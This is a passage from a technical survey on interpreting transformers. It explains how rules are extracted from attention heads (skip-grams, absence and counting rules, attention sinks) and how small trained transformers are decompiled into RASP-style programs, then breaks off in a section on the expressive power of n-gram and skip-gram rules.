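Rules for attention heads describe how earlier text affects the current position, which bigram rules do not. In 2025 work on attention features, Friedman and colleagues extracted such rules from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They rewrote a head's arithmetic in a rule-like form, rather than fitting rules to the model's outputs, and then tested how well a short list of those rules predicts what the head does.

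### From weights to pairs of features

The derivation starts by writing the head's input as a sum of features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. If x_i is the vector that enters the attention layer at position i, then

x_i ≈ Σ_k f_k(x_i) d_k

where d_k is the direction of feature k and f_k(x_i) is its activation, which is zero for most features at any one position. The autoencoder misses part of the vector, and the analysis ignores that part.

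The head's output at position t is the sum of W_V x_i over the positions so far, weighted by the attention a_{t,i}, where W_V is a table of weights. A second autoencoder describes this output. For an output feature with direction u, replacing x_i with its features gives

activation = max(0, Σ_i Σ_k a_{t,i} f_k(x_i) value(k)), with value(k) = (W_V d_k) · u

The value score, value(k), measures how much input feature k raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to a position where k is active.

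The attention weights also depend on features. Before the softmax, the score between positions t and i is

s_{t,i} = Σ_q Σ_k f_q(x_t) f_k(x_i) attn(q, k), with attn(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k)

Here q is a "query" feature at the current position, k is a "key" feature at the position the head might attend to, and W_Q and W_K are two more tables of weights. The attention score attn(q, k) is high if the head tends to attend from q back to k. Softmax then sets each a_{t,i} to e^{s_{t,i}} divided by the sum of these exponentials over all positions up to t.

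In the first layer, the input features correspond closely to particular tokens, so a pair of features describes a pattern in the text. For one output feature, the key "If" has a value score of 0.139, and its highest attention score, 0.132, is with the query "then". This gives the rule "'If' … 'then' → feature", and the texts that most activate the feature do contain "If" followed later by "then". The rule's conclusion is a feature rather than a word, and Friedman and colleagues do not work out which next tokens each output feature makes more likely, so their rules cover one step of the computation.

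Elhage and colleagues had already divided a head into a part that determines where it attends and a part that determines how attending there affects the output. Suppose one head makes "account" more likely after "take … into" and "granted" more likely after "take … for". Because of this division, attending to "take" has the same effect from either position, so the head must also make "granted" more likely after "take … into". A list of only the sensible combinations would misdescribe the head, although other parts of the network may correct the head's mistake.

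### Promotion, suppression and counting

A pair with a high attention score and a positive value score gives a skip-gram rule. If the value score is negative, the pair gives an absence rule, meaning the output feature is active only when that key is absent. In the earlier example of a Canadian city followed by "speaks", "Montreal" is an exception that suppresses "English". A counting rule arises when a text contains both promoting and suppressing keys and the outcome depends on the number of each.

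These rules interact because attention weights sum to one, so more attention to one token means less for the others. Suppose a promoting token has a score of 2 and a value of +1, a neutral token has a score and a value of 0, and a suppressing token, or distractor, has a score of 3 and a value of −0.5. The exponentials of their scores are e² ≈ 7.39, e⁰ = 1 and e³ ≈ 20.09.

| Tokens in the text | Weighted sum | Output |
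|---|---|---|
| One promoting, one neutral | 7.39 / 8.39 | 0.88 |
| One promoting, one neutral, one distractor | (7.39 − 10.04) / 28.48 | −0.09, so the feature is off |
| Two promoting, one neutral, one distractor | (14.78 − 10.04) / 35.86 | 0.13 |

The skip-gram rule "promoting token → feature" is wrong about the text with one promoting token and one distractor. Adding "unless there is a distractor" corrects that case but makes the rule wrong about the text with two promoting tokens. An exact rule has to compare the counts, because the feature is on only if there are more than 1.36 promoting tokens for each distractor. A majority isn't always enough. Two promoting tokens outweigh one distractor and three outweigh two, but it takes five to outweigh three. Neutral tokens bring the output closer to zero without changing its sign. With no distractor, increasing the neutral tokens from one to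 ten lowers the output from 0.88 to 0.42.

Counting can also occur without a distractor. Suppose the first token of the text and each occurrence of "games" receive the same score, and only "games" has a nonzero value, +1. One occurrence gives an output of 1/2, two give 2/3 and three give 3/4. A later part of the network that responds only to outputs above 0.6 would then respond only when "games" has occurred at least twice. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature in GPT-2 small whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times. They give examples of counting rules but do not estimate how common such rules are.

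The first token acts here as an attention sink, which receives attention that has no other use. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) explains that a softmax head needs a sink because it must always attend to something. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a model should act only when a trigger is present, and proves that a single-layer softmax model can make its error vanishingly small only by putting nearly all of its attention on a fixed sink token wherever there is no trigger. High attention to the first token may therefore mean only that no rule applies. The same paper mentions a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends to the sink in ordinary text. A skip-gram rule learned from this head's behavior on code would wrongly predict that it is active in an essay.

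### Extracting rules from GPT-2 small

The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so there are more than 600 million possible query-key pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways.

Weight-based ranking multiplies each pair's attention score by its value score and needs no text. Gradient-based ranking uses a small set of training texts. It multiplies each pair's attention score by a number m, initially 1, and calculates how much the output feature would change if m changed slightly. A pair that has large weights but rarely occurs in real text can rank high by weight but low by gradient.

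The top pairs, joined by OR, form a single rule. It predicts that the output feature is active at a token if, for at least one pair, the query feature is active at that token and the key feature is active at that token or an earlier one. The rule leaves out the softmax, so it cannot represent distractors or counts.

Friedman and colleagues tested 100 output features from each head. The positive examples for a feature were the texts that activated it most strongly, out of 50,000 sequences of 64 tokens. The negative examples were random texts in which its activation was zero. The paper's main text reports 100 examples of each kind and its appendix reports 150, but in both cases about 50 of each are left for testing.

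Around 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. Gradient-based ranking had higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. The scoring may exaggerate the difference in precision, because a rule list that never fires counts as perfectly precise. For example, if the lists for 40 of 100 features never fire and the lists for the other 60 have a precision of 0.80, the average is 0.88.

A hundred rules can be manageable if they share a theme. For example, one feature that responds to text about cars pairs keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" with queries such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat". The list is long, but a reader can check each term separately because the terms don't interact.

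The rules fit less well in higher layers, and those layers needed more of them. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the input features may be part of the problem. Earlier layers have also mixed in information from other positions, so a feature active at a token may reflect text from several sentences before. Turning such a feature into a condition on the text would require further rules for the earlier layers.

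### An easier test than ordinary text

The test compares a feature's strongest activations with exact zeros and leaves out everything in between. It also includes few near misses, texts that resemble the positive examples but don't activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision.

The measured precision also depends on the test having equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Suppose a rule list fires on 90 per cent of positive examples and 10 per cent of negative ones. In a balanced test, its precision is 90 per cent. If the feature is active at one in 100 tokens of ordinary text, the list fires correctly on 90 of 10,000 tokens and wrongly on 990, a precision of about 8 per cent. The good results therefore show that skip-grams can separate clear cases, but not that someone reading ordinary text could use the list to tell when the feature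 is active.

Rules taken from the weights still have an advantage over the surrogates described earlier, which can rely on any cue that correlates with the right answer. A pair with high attention and value scores is a real connection in the network. But the list omits many other connections, and the test does not measure whether the feature affects the model's next token.

### How common are absence rules?

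Friedman and colleagues report absence rules for over a quarter of features in the first layer, over a third of skip-gram features (apparently also in the first layer), and most skip-gram features across the model. The figure for the whole model is higher because distractors become more common in later layers. The two first-layer figures seem to be fractions of different totals. They would be consistent if about three quarters of first-layer features were skip-gram features, but the paper does not state that proportion.

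All three figures count connections in the weights, not effects on text. For each output feature, the researchers took only the strongest key-query pair. They then checked whether any other key had both a higher attention score with that query and a negative value score. They set no minimum size for the negative score, and with 24,576 candidate keys, some may qualify without having much effect. But checking only one pair per feature misses distractors that compete with the other pairs.

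One example is a feature that is active at the end of web addresses, where "://" precedes "com", but not when the text contains "twitter".

| Key | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

"twitter" has a value score so close to zero that it must suppress the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". If the two key features were equally active, "twitter" would need 17 times as much attention as "://" to bring their combined contribution below zero. Many absence rules may similarly weaken a feature without switching it off.

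Evidence from text supports the general effect. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples with a skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor, and these examples had lower activations on average. For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues then put one to four copies of a distracting word at the start of texts that contained the pattern. Activation fell as they added more copies. Some of the drop could be dilution, since any added word takes some attention. In the softmax example, a second neutral token lowers the output from 0.88 to 0.79. Adding neutral words as a control would separate dilution from the distractor's specific effect.

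### Why the strongest examples hide absence rules

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. For the web-address feature, these texts would all contain addresses and none would contain "twitter". But they would also lack thousands of other words, so a reader couldn't tell from them that the absence of "twitter" matters. The reader would probably describe the feature as "the end of a web address" and be wrong about Twitter links.

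Finding an exception to a skip-gram rule from examples requires texts that contain the skip-gram but have low activation. The examples with the highest activation exclude such texts by definition, and random texts with zero activation will rarely contain the skip-gram. In the weights, the exception appears as a high attention score paired with a negative value score, even if no one has collected a text that contains it. This is probably the best reason to extract rules from weights, although the lists that Friedman and colleagues tested contain only skip-grams.

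Weights alone are not enough to predict attention, however, because the share each token receives depends on which other tokens are in the text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also calculates attention scores between pairs of features from the weights, then applies softmax across the whole dictionary. The result is the share of attention that one feature would give another if every feature in the dictionary were present. A real text contains far fewer features, so the actual share can be very different.

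### Explaining attention one prompt at a time

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already broken attention scores into pairs of features in case studies, and Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did the same for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Kamath and colleagues take a single prompt, list the pairs that contribute most to an attention score, and check the explanation by changing features inside the model. Their explanation is local to that prompt, whereas Friedman and colleagues look for rules that hold for all texts.

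One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend from the second "Aunt" to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When the researchers kept the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. A rule may therefore describe a head correctly even if changing that head alone has little visible effect on the output.

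Another prompt is a question about whether a banana is yellow. In some heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score and the pair "red" and "banana" lowers it, while in others the effects are reversed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Here a pair reduces attention directly, whereas Friedman and colleagues' absence rules cover only keys that draw attention away from another token.

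Kamath and colleagues can list negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. Their method also explains the score at only one position at a time, but the final attention to that position depends on the scores at every other position too.

### When the obvious rule is incomplete

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two tokens of a year. The model reads 1776 as "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". The pairs of features behind individual examples suggested a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers put one year after another into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed that limit.

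The same head also links the pieces of long words and links each new line to an earlier one. Its activations for these three behaviours form separate clusters, so a single rule for the whole head would combine unrelated things.

Another head seems to pick out the item that doesn't belong in a list. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. A person can state this rule in one line, but a list of skip-grams over tokens would need separate entries for every country and its cities.

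The rule was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, where an earlier head had added information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, which is consistent with the rule. Although the rule was correct here, nobody could have applied it by looking only at the word "a".

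Luger and colleagues leave open how often heads use competition to set priorities, as in the short decision list "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". A head can implement this rule by scoring A much higher than B. With scores of 5 and 0, A receives more than 99 per cent of the attention when both are present, and B receives all of it when A is absent. Studying one pair of tokens at a time cannot reveal such a rule.

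### How much of the attention score is left over?

A list of feature pairs is more useful with a measure of what it omits. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They collect pairs of query and key vectors that match on a chosen property, such as being about fruit, and pairs that don't. They average the query-key products in each group, then subtract one average from the other to isolate the directions through which a match raises attention.

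The method was tested on heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Swapping the components along these directions between two items moved attention from one to the other, for example from a fruit to an animal, but not all of it, so the heads must also use something else.

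In a second task, the prompt states which object is in which box and then asks about one of the objects. Some heads found the right box using both the object's identity and its place in the order. Lee and colleagues could calculate how much each property contributed to every attention score, but part of the score remained unexplained. Their method requires researchers to choose the property in advance, so they can use it to confirm and measure a suspected rule but not to discover an unexpected one.

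### Programs that imitate attention patterns

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe attention without using internal features. They showed a language model examples of where a head attends and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. A simple program might put all the attention on the previous token or the first one. They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

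overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where A is the head's attention and Â is the program's, and both sums cover every pair of tokens. If the head divides its attention 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three tokens and the program puts everything on the first, the overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54 per cent.

Hayes and colleagues then chose the best program for each head from the whole collection. The mean overlap was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower figures for GPT-2 (61 per cent) and TinyLlama (67 per cent). For about 96 per cent of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head, which suggests that a few general patterns account for much of the overlap.

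Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with programs in place of the heads' attention patterns. This is a stronger test than overlap because it measures the effect on the model's predictions. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent on average. But in TinyLlama, removing the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. The researchers conclude that many of the first heads they replaced were attention sinks, which contribute little. The programs' advantage over removal came from heads replaced later.

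Replacing heads with programs of the wrong type harmed the model far more than removing them. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent by the time 5 to 10 per cent of heads had been replaced, probably because heads that normally do nothing brought in irrelevant information. So a program such as "attend to the first token" can accurately describe a head and still reveal little about how the model makes predictions. The programs also cover only where a head attends, and the model's own weights still determine what information it takes from there.

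Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself to make its attention easier to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, they trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on every attention link between tokens, while holding its prediction error close to the original level. Only 0.22 per cent of the links remained active. They needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original model to account for 90 per cent of the influence of one feature on another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty before. Rules for the new model should be shorter. However, they would describe the original GPT-2 only if the extra training had preserved how it computes the answer, and the drop from more than forty heads to five suggests that it did not.

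## Can a whole transformer be rewritten as a short program?

Rules for single attention heads do not describe how heads and MLP layers work together to produce an answer, but a program can, because each line can use the results of earlier lines. Researchers have extracted complete programs, some only three lines long, from small transformers trained on a single task, but not from a large language model.

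Most of this work uses RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program works on lists with one value for each position in the text, and has three main operations:

- Select compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. It corresponds to a head's choice of where to attend.
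- Aggregate averages the values at the marked positions, which corresponds to the head's output.
- Element-wise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does.

Take the text "hey", with positions 0, 1 and 2. Selecting all earlier positions marks nothing for "h", the "h" for "e", and both "h" and "e" for "y". If the three positions hold the values 1, 2 and 3, aggregate averages the selected values and returns 0, 1 and 1.5, with 0 for "h" because nothing was selected. To reverse a text, a program selects, for each position, the one equally far from the other end and aggregates the letters, which turns "hey" into "yeh".

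### Programs into transformers, and transformers built as programs

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues wrote *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that converts a RASP program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which program the network runs. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used it to generate many pairs of programs and weights, then trained a model on these pairs to recover the code from the weights. However, compiled networks keep each variable in a separate place, which ordinary training does not encourage.

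*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) instead restricts the network so that software can always convert it to Python after training. Each head reads one named variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table pairs each query value with one key value, and the head copies from the nearest position that matches. A second kind of head counts matches, and the MLP layers are lookup tables. Gradient-based training cannot handle these all-or-nothing choices directly, so it starts with mixtures of the options and gradually shifts the weight onto one. The trained networks performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks including sorting, bracket matching and text classification.

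Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these networks on nine small tasks and counted how many complete answers were right. These are scores for some of the best ones:

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Sort a list | 100% | 100% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
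| Add two numbers, with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Add two numbers | 75.1% | 2.7% |

These figures measure task accuracy. The program is perfectly faithful to the final network, in which every choice is already all-or-nothing, but not to the mixtures used in training. In one addition run, the mixed version got 90.5 per cent of answers completely right at its best point, while the program extracted at that point got 14.2 per cent.

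The code helped explain some errors. The counting program made no mistakes on its test sample, but it output six when the input was seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted the 4s correctly but could not output "seven", because no training example had that answer. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs. An exhaustive check like this can't miss errors as a sampled test can, but it is feasible only when the inputs are very short.

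The ranking programs were much harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program should have answered 4, 3, 1 but gave 4, 4, 1. Without the count of 4s, 3 scored slightly higher than 4 at the second place (15.894 to 15.797). The count was correct, but it lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so the program chose 4. Lee and colleagues could trace single errors like this, but the program had more than 2,000 lines and they did not recover its overall algorithm.

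### An exact translation with 16 million lines

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate ordinary trained transformers into programs in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, then remove as much of each program as they can. D-RASP uses scores and a softmax instead of RASP's yes-or-no selection, so it can represent real attention exactly.

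They prove that for any transformer of the GPT-2 type that meets one condition, there is a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs, and that the program can be calculated from the weights. The condition concerns layer norm, a step that rescales the vector entering each attention or MLP layer:

LayerNorm(x) = γ (x − x̄) / √(σ²(x) + ε) + β

Here x̄ and σ²(x) are the mean and variance of the numbers in x, γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant. The condition is that replacing this formula with γ′(x − x̄) + β, where γ′ is fixed, has a negligible effect on the outputs. The translation treats x as a sum of separate contributions, such as one from the token and one from its position. Dividing by the standard deviation mixes these contributions because the divisor depends on all of them, while multiplying by a fixed γ′ keeps them separate.

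The program starts with two variables, the token and the position. A head's attention score multiplies information from the current position by information from another position. Two variables on each side give four products (token with token, token with position, and so on), and each product becomes a select line. Two aggregate lines then collect the tokens and the positions. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes 13 lines, including the MLP layer and the output.

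Later layers have many more variables to combine. If v variables enter a layer, each head needs v² select lines and v aggregate lines, and creates v new variables. With four heads, v variables become 5v. Huang and colleagues also try to split the MLP layer into a separate function for each variable, which doubles the number to 10v. For a transformer with four layers of four heads, their formula gives:

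| Part of the network | Variables entering | Lines of program |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Layer 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| Layer 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| Layer 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |
| Output | 20,000 | 20,002 |
| Total | | 16,201,616 |

The translation's length grows exponentially with depth because each variable stands for one path through the network, and every layer multiplies the number of paths. The translation has perfect fidelity, but it is too long to be useful to a reader.

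### Removing lines and naming matrices

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces whatever the connection carried with a learned constant, the same at every position. They then train the gates to minimise

(difference from the original network's predictions) + λ × (number of open gates)

A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program. The method avoids writing out the millions of lines by first removing connections between whole heads and MLP layers, which eliminates every line that depends on those connections. It then examines individual paths and selects operations.

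Next, they try to replace each remaining matrix with a primitive, a simple named pattern. One primitive is "key = query", a matrix with large values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which selects positions where two variables match. Another is "key = query − 1", which selects the previous position. For MLP layers, one primitive keeps only the largest entry of a list. They keep a replacement if the program still agrees with the network often enough.

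Huang and colleagues require the program and the network to make the same prediction at every scored position on at least 90 per cent of inputs. This is a strict test for long answers.

For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three. The first line averages all the tokens so far to get each character's share. The second uses these shares as scores and ignores the markers for the start and end of the string. The third turns the scores into a prediction. In "obro", "o" has twice the share of "b" or "r", so the program predicts "o". The program for a one-layer network trained on the same task started with 56 lines and ended up equivalent to this one.

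### Copying a list, line by line

Another network learned to copy a list of numbers in which none occurs twice. After a start marker, the list and a separator, it has to write the list again and then an end marker. In slightly simplified notation, the extracted program is:

1. s1 = select(query: position, key: position, where key = query − 1)
2. a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
3. s2 = select(query: token, key: a1, where key = query)
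4. a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
5. scores1 = a2, ignoring markers
6. scores2 = a fixed bonus for the end marker
7. prediction = softmax(scores1 + scores2)

Suppose the list is 7, 3, 9 and the network has already written 7 and 3. Lines 1 and 2 record the token before each position:

| Token | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (token before it) | none | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 |

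The current token is the 3 at the end. Line 3 selects the position where a1 is 3, which holds the 9. Line 4 fetches that token and line 5 gives it a high score, so the network writes 9. At the next step, the position where a1 is 9 holds the separator. Line 5 ignores it, so no number gets a high score, and the bonus in line 6 makes the end marker score highest. A special case in line 3 handles the first number by making the separator match the position just after the start marker.

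Finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating what followed it is known as an induction head, and researchers had predicted that transformers would copy such lists this way. The program also shows a weakness with repeated numbers. In the list 7, 3, 7, 9, both 3 and 9 follow 7, so lines 3 and 4 would return an equal mixture of the two.

A program for brackets nested up to four deep shows how a network can count when the aggregate operation returns only averages. Its first line calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. There is always exactly one start marker, so dividing another share by the marker's share gives a count. After two opening brackets and one closing one, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Subtracting the closing share from the opening share and dividing by the marker's share gives the current depth, 1. The program allows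 another opening bracket only while the depth is below four, and allows the string to end only when it is zero.

### Which networks yield a program?

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023) conjectures that transformers trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task. Huang and colleagues tested whether such networks contain the programs. They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of up to 150, and kept the one that performed best on long inputs for each task.

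| Tasks | Networks handle longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | no | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, copying lists with repeated symbols, and parity (whether the number of 1s is even). Among the languages that did not generalise, the three failures were Tomita grammars 3, 5 and 6. Grammars 5 and 6 are also the two for which clustering failed to recover correct automata from LSTMs and GRUs.

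High agreement is weak evidence of mechanistic faithfulness on these tasks, because any correct program would agree with networks that are nearly always right. Huang and colleagues' method of obtaining the programs provides better evidence. Every line begins as part of the network's own computation, and the network still gives the same answers when constants replace nearly everything else. This shows that the remaining parts are sufficient, although some of the removed parts may also contribute when the network is intact.

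The step that makes the programs readable replaces their operations with primitives, but it replaced only 34 per cent of select operations and 19 per cent of MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from charts of their values. Average agreement was 95 per cent both before and after this step, but it fell sharply for a few programs. One fell from 92 to 80 per cent and another from 94 to 86, both below the threshold that Huang and colleagues had used to count programs as successes. For each of these two tasks, another program stayed above the threshold.

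### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks rather than to their method. They think a network that breaks down on longer inputs has probably learned a collection of shortcuts instead of a general procedure, so they would not expect it to contain a short program. Some of their evidence supports this. Among networks trained to count from one number to another, one that handled long inputs yielded a program, while one that failed on them did not. Restoring the original layer norm rarely helped, since most of the networks that failed still needed a large share of their connections.

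But part of the link between generalisation and extraction comes from the test, which requires the program to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens. These include lengths at which a network that does not generalise gives erratic answers. Huang and colleagues examined six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and poor on the longest inputs. When they required agreement only up to 50 tokens, they could extract programs from three of the six, so those three did have a simpler description for the inputs they could handle. For the other three, agreement was still close to zero once the simplified layer norm was in place.

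Some networks failed because they had not learned the task. Even at the lengths they were trained on, the addition network was right on only 50 per cent of inputs and the network for grammar 6 on 68 per cent. Their failures therefore do not help to decide between the two readings.

On five languages the networks generalised but extraction failed, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that failure means there is no program. One of these languages is brackets nested up to three deep. Extraction worked for depths of two, four and twelve, and the network for depth three was correct on every test length. A short program for depth three exists, because we can get one by changing "four" to "three" in the program above. The network may solve the task in another way, or its layer norm may perform part of the computation, which the translation does not allow. Extraction might have succeeded on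 a second network trained on the same language.

Another of the five languages uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2, and requires the last symbol other than 2 to be a 0. Here the failure fits the theory, which predicts that a closely related dialect of RASP cannot express the language. The network still scored 100 per cent, perhaps because the test strings were too easy to expose its errors.

Results from repeated training also weaken the link between handling longer inputs and yielding a program. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to copy lists in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. All ten handled longer inputs, but only seven yielded a program. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten met the standard for longer inputs, yet two yielded programs.

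A successful extraction is informative, but a failed one could have several explanations. Researchers could find out how often the method misses an existing program by running it on networks with known programs, as Sovrano did with planted rules.

### Several programs for the same behaviour

The repeated training runs also show how much programs vary between networks that do the same task.

| Task | Networks with a program, out of 10 | Different sets of remaining connections | Different programs |
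|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Sort a list | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy a list, no repeated numbers | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy it in reverse | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copy a list, no repeated pairs | 7 | 7 | 4 |

On the task of finding the most frequent character, ten networks that used their heads in seven different ways gave the same program. This is an advantage over diagrams of connections, since a program does not depend on which head or layer performs a step. On the harder copying tasks, however, networks that behaved much the same gave different programs.

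The program can change while a single network is training. At step 3,300, a network copying lists that had no repeated pairs looked for earlier places that matched the current token, looked separately for places that matched the previous token, and added the two results. Later in training, it first combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable and matched on that. It was nearly always right at both points, so the change in method was hard to detect from its answers.

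One trained network can also yield different programs, depending on how strongly the pruning favours short ones. For each of 21 networks, Huang and colleagues compared all the pruning runs that reached 90 per cent agreement with the network. For ten networks, every run gave the same program. For seven more, the programs were longer or shorter versions of one another. For the remaining four, at least one run kept some connections missing from the chosen set and dropped others that were in it. Agreement with the network does not determine which of these programs to prefer, and the shortest is only the easiest to read.

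Sun and Toneva (2026) give a clearer example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers with different weights, all at least 96 per cent accurate. By the a + b − 1 bound, any two of these 600 networks agree on at least 92 per cent of inputs, even if they run different programs.

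Their test for telling such networks apart uses activations instead of outputs. It changes parts of network A that do not affect its answers, to make a variant that should still run the same program. It then checks whether the variant's activations are closer to those of A or of network B, and repeats this with the roles reversed. If neither is consistently closer, the score is near 1 and the networks probably share a program. If the variant is always closer to its own original, the score is 0. Networks with the same program scored high, different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and sorting compared with counting averaged 0.01. The test can therefore detect that two networks work differently without identifying either program.

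### Large language models

Huang and colleagues state in the slides for their paper that a large language model as a whole probably has no short RASP program. In the paper, they attribute this to the extremely varied text such models learn from, which includes grammar and facts about the world, while each of the small networks learned one task. A language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads, which other researchers have found in real language models, are essentially the copying program above.

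Size is an obstacle even for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. By the earlier formula, its exact translation would have about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing them all out, but the remaining lines would be much harder to read than those for the small networks. Those networks used at most about 150 ordinary tokens, so a chart of how strongly each token attends to every other has at most about 22,500 cells. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the chart would have about 2.5 billion cells.

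The layer-norm condition is perhaps less of a barrier. Huang and colleagues cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who found that further training can make language models meet this condition with little loss in performance. But a program extracted afterwards would describe the retrained model and not necessarily the original, as with Draye and colleagues' retrained GPT-2.

Sun and Toneva's test suggests a way to use small models as stand-ins for larger ones. They applied it to sentences such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Anna gave the keys to", which a model should complete with "Tom". Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two. On this task, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters appeared to work the same way as one with 2.8 billion, so an explanation of the smaller model might also hold for the larger one.

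## What can each kind of rule express?

Rules of a given form may be unable to express some patterns, no matter how many rules an extraction method produces. Theorists compare rule languages by which sets of texts each can define when texts can be any length. One rule language is more powerful than another if it can express everything the other can and at least one thing more.

### From single words to word order

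The weakest rules test only which words are present. "Not good, bad" and "not bad, good" contain the same three words, so every word-presence predicate has the same value for both, and no combination of them, in DNF or any other form, can label the first text negative and the second positive. Counting the words doesn't help, because each occurs once in both texts.

N-gram rules test for unbroken phrases. The rule "contains 'not good'" is true of the first text and false of the second. A set of strings is locally testable if the phrases of some fixed length in a string, together with its beginning and end, determine whether the string belongs to the set. Skip-gram rules, which allow gaps between the words, define piecewise testable sets. The skip-gram "not … good" occurs in both texts, so it can't separate them. The skip-gram "good … bad" can, but it ignores the negation, and a rule using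 it would also label "good, not bad" negative.

N-grams and skip-grams can each express something the other cannot:

- Take "not" and "good" with five copies of "very" before, between and after them, then swap "not" and "good". Both texts contain exactly the same phrases of up to five words, so rules about such phrases cannot tell which word came first. A longer gap defeats longer phrases.
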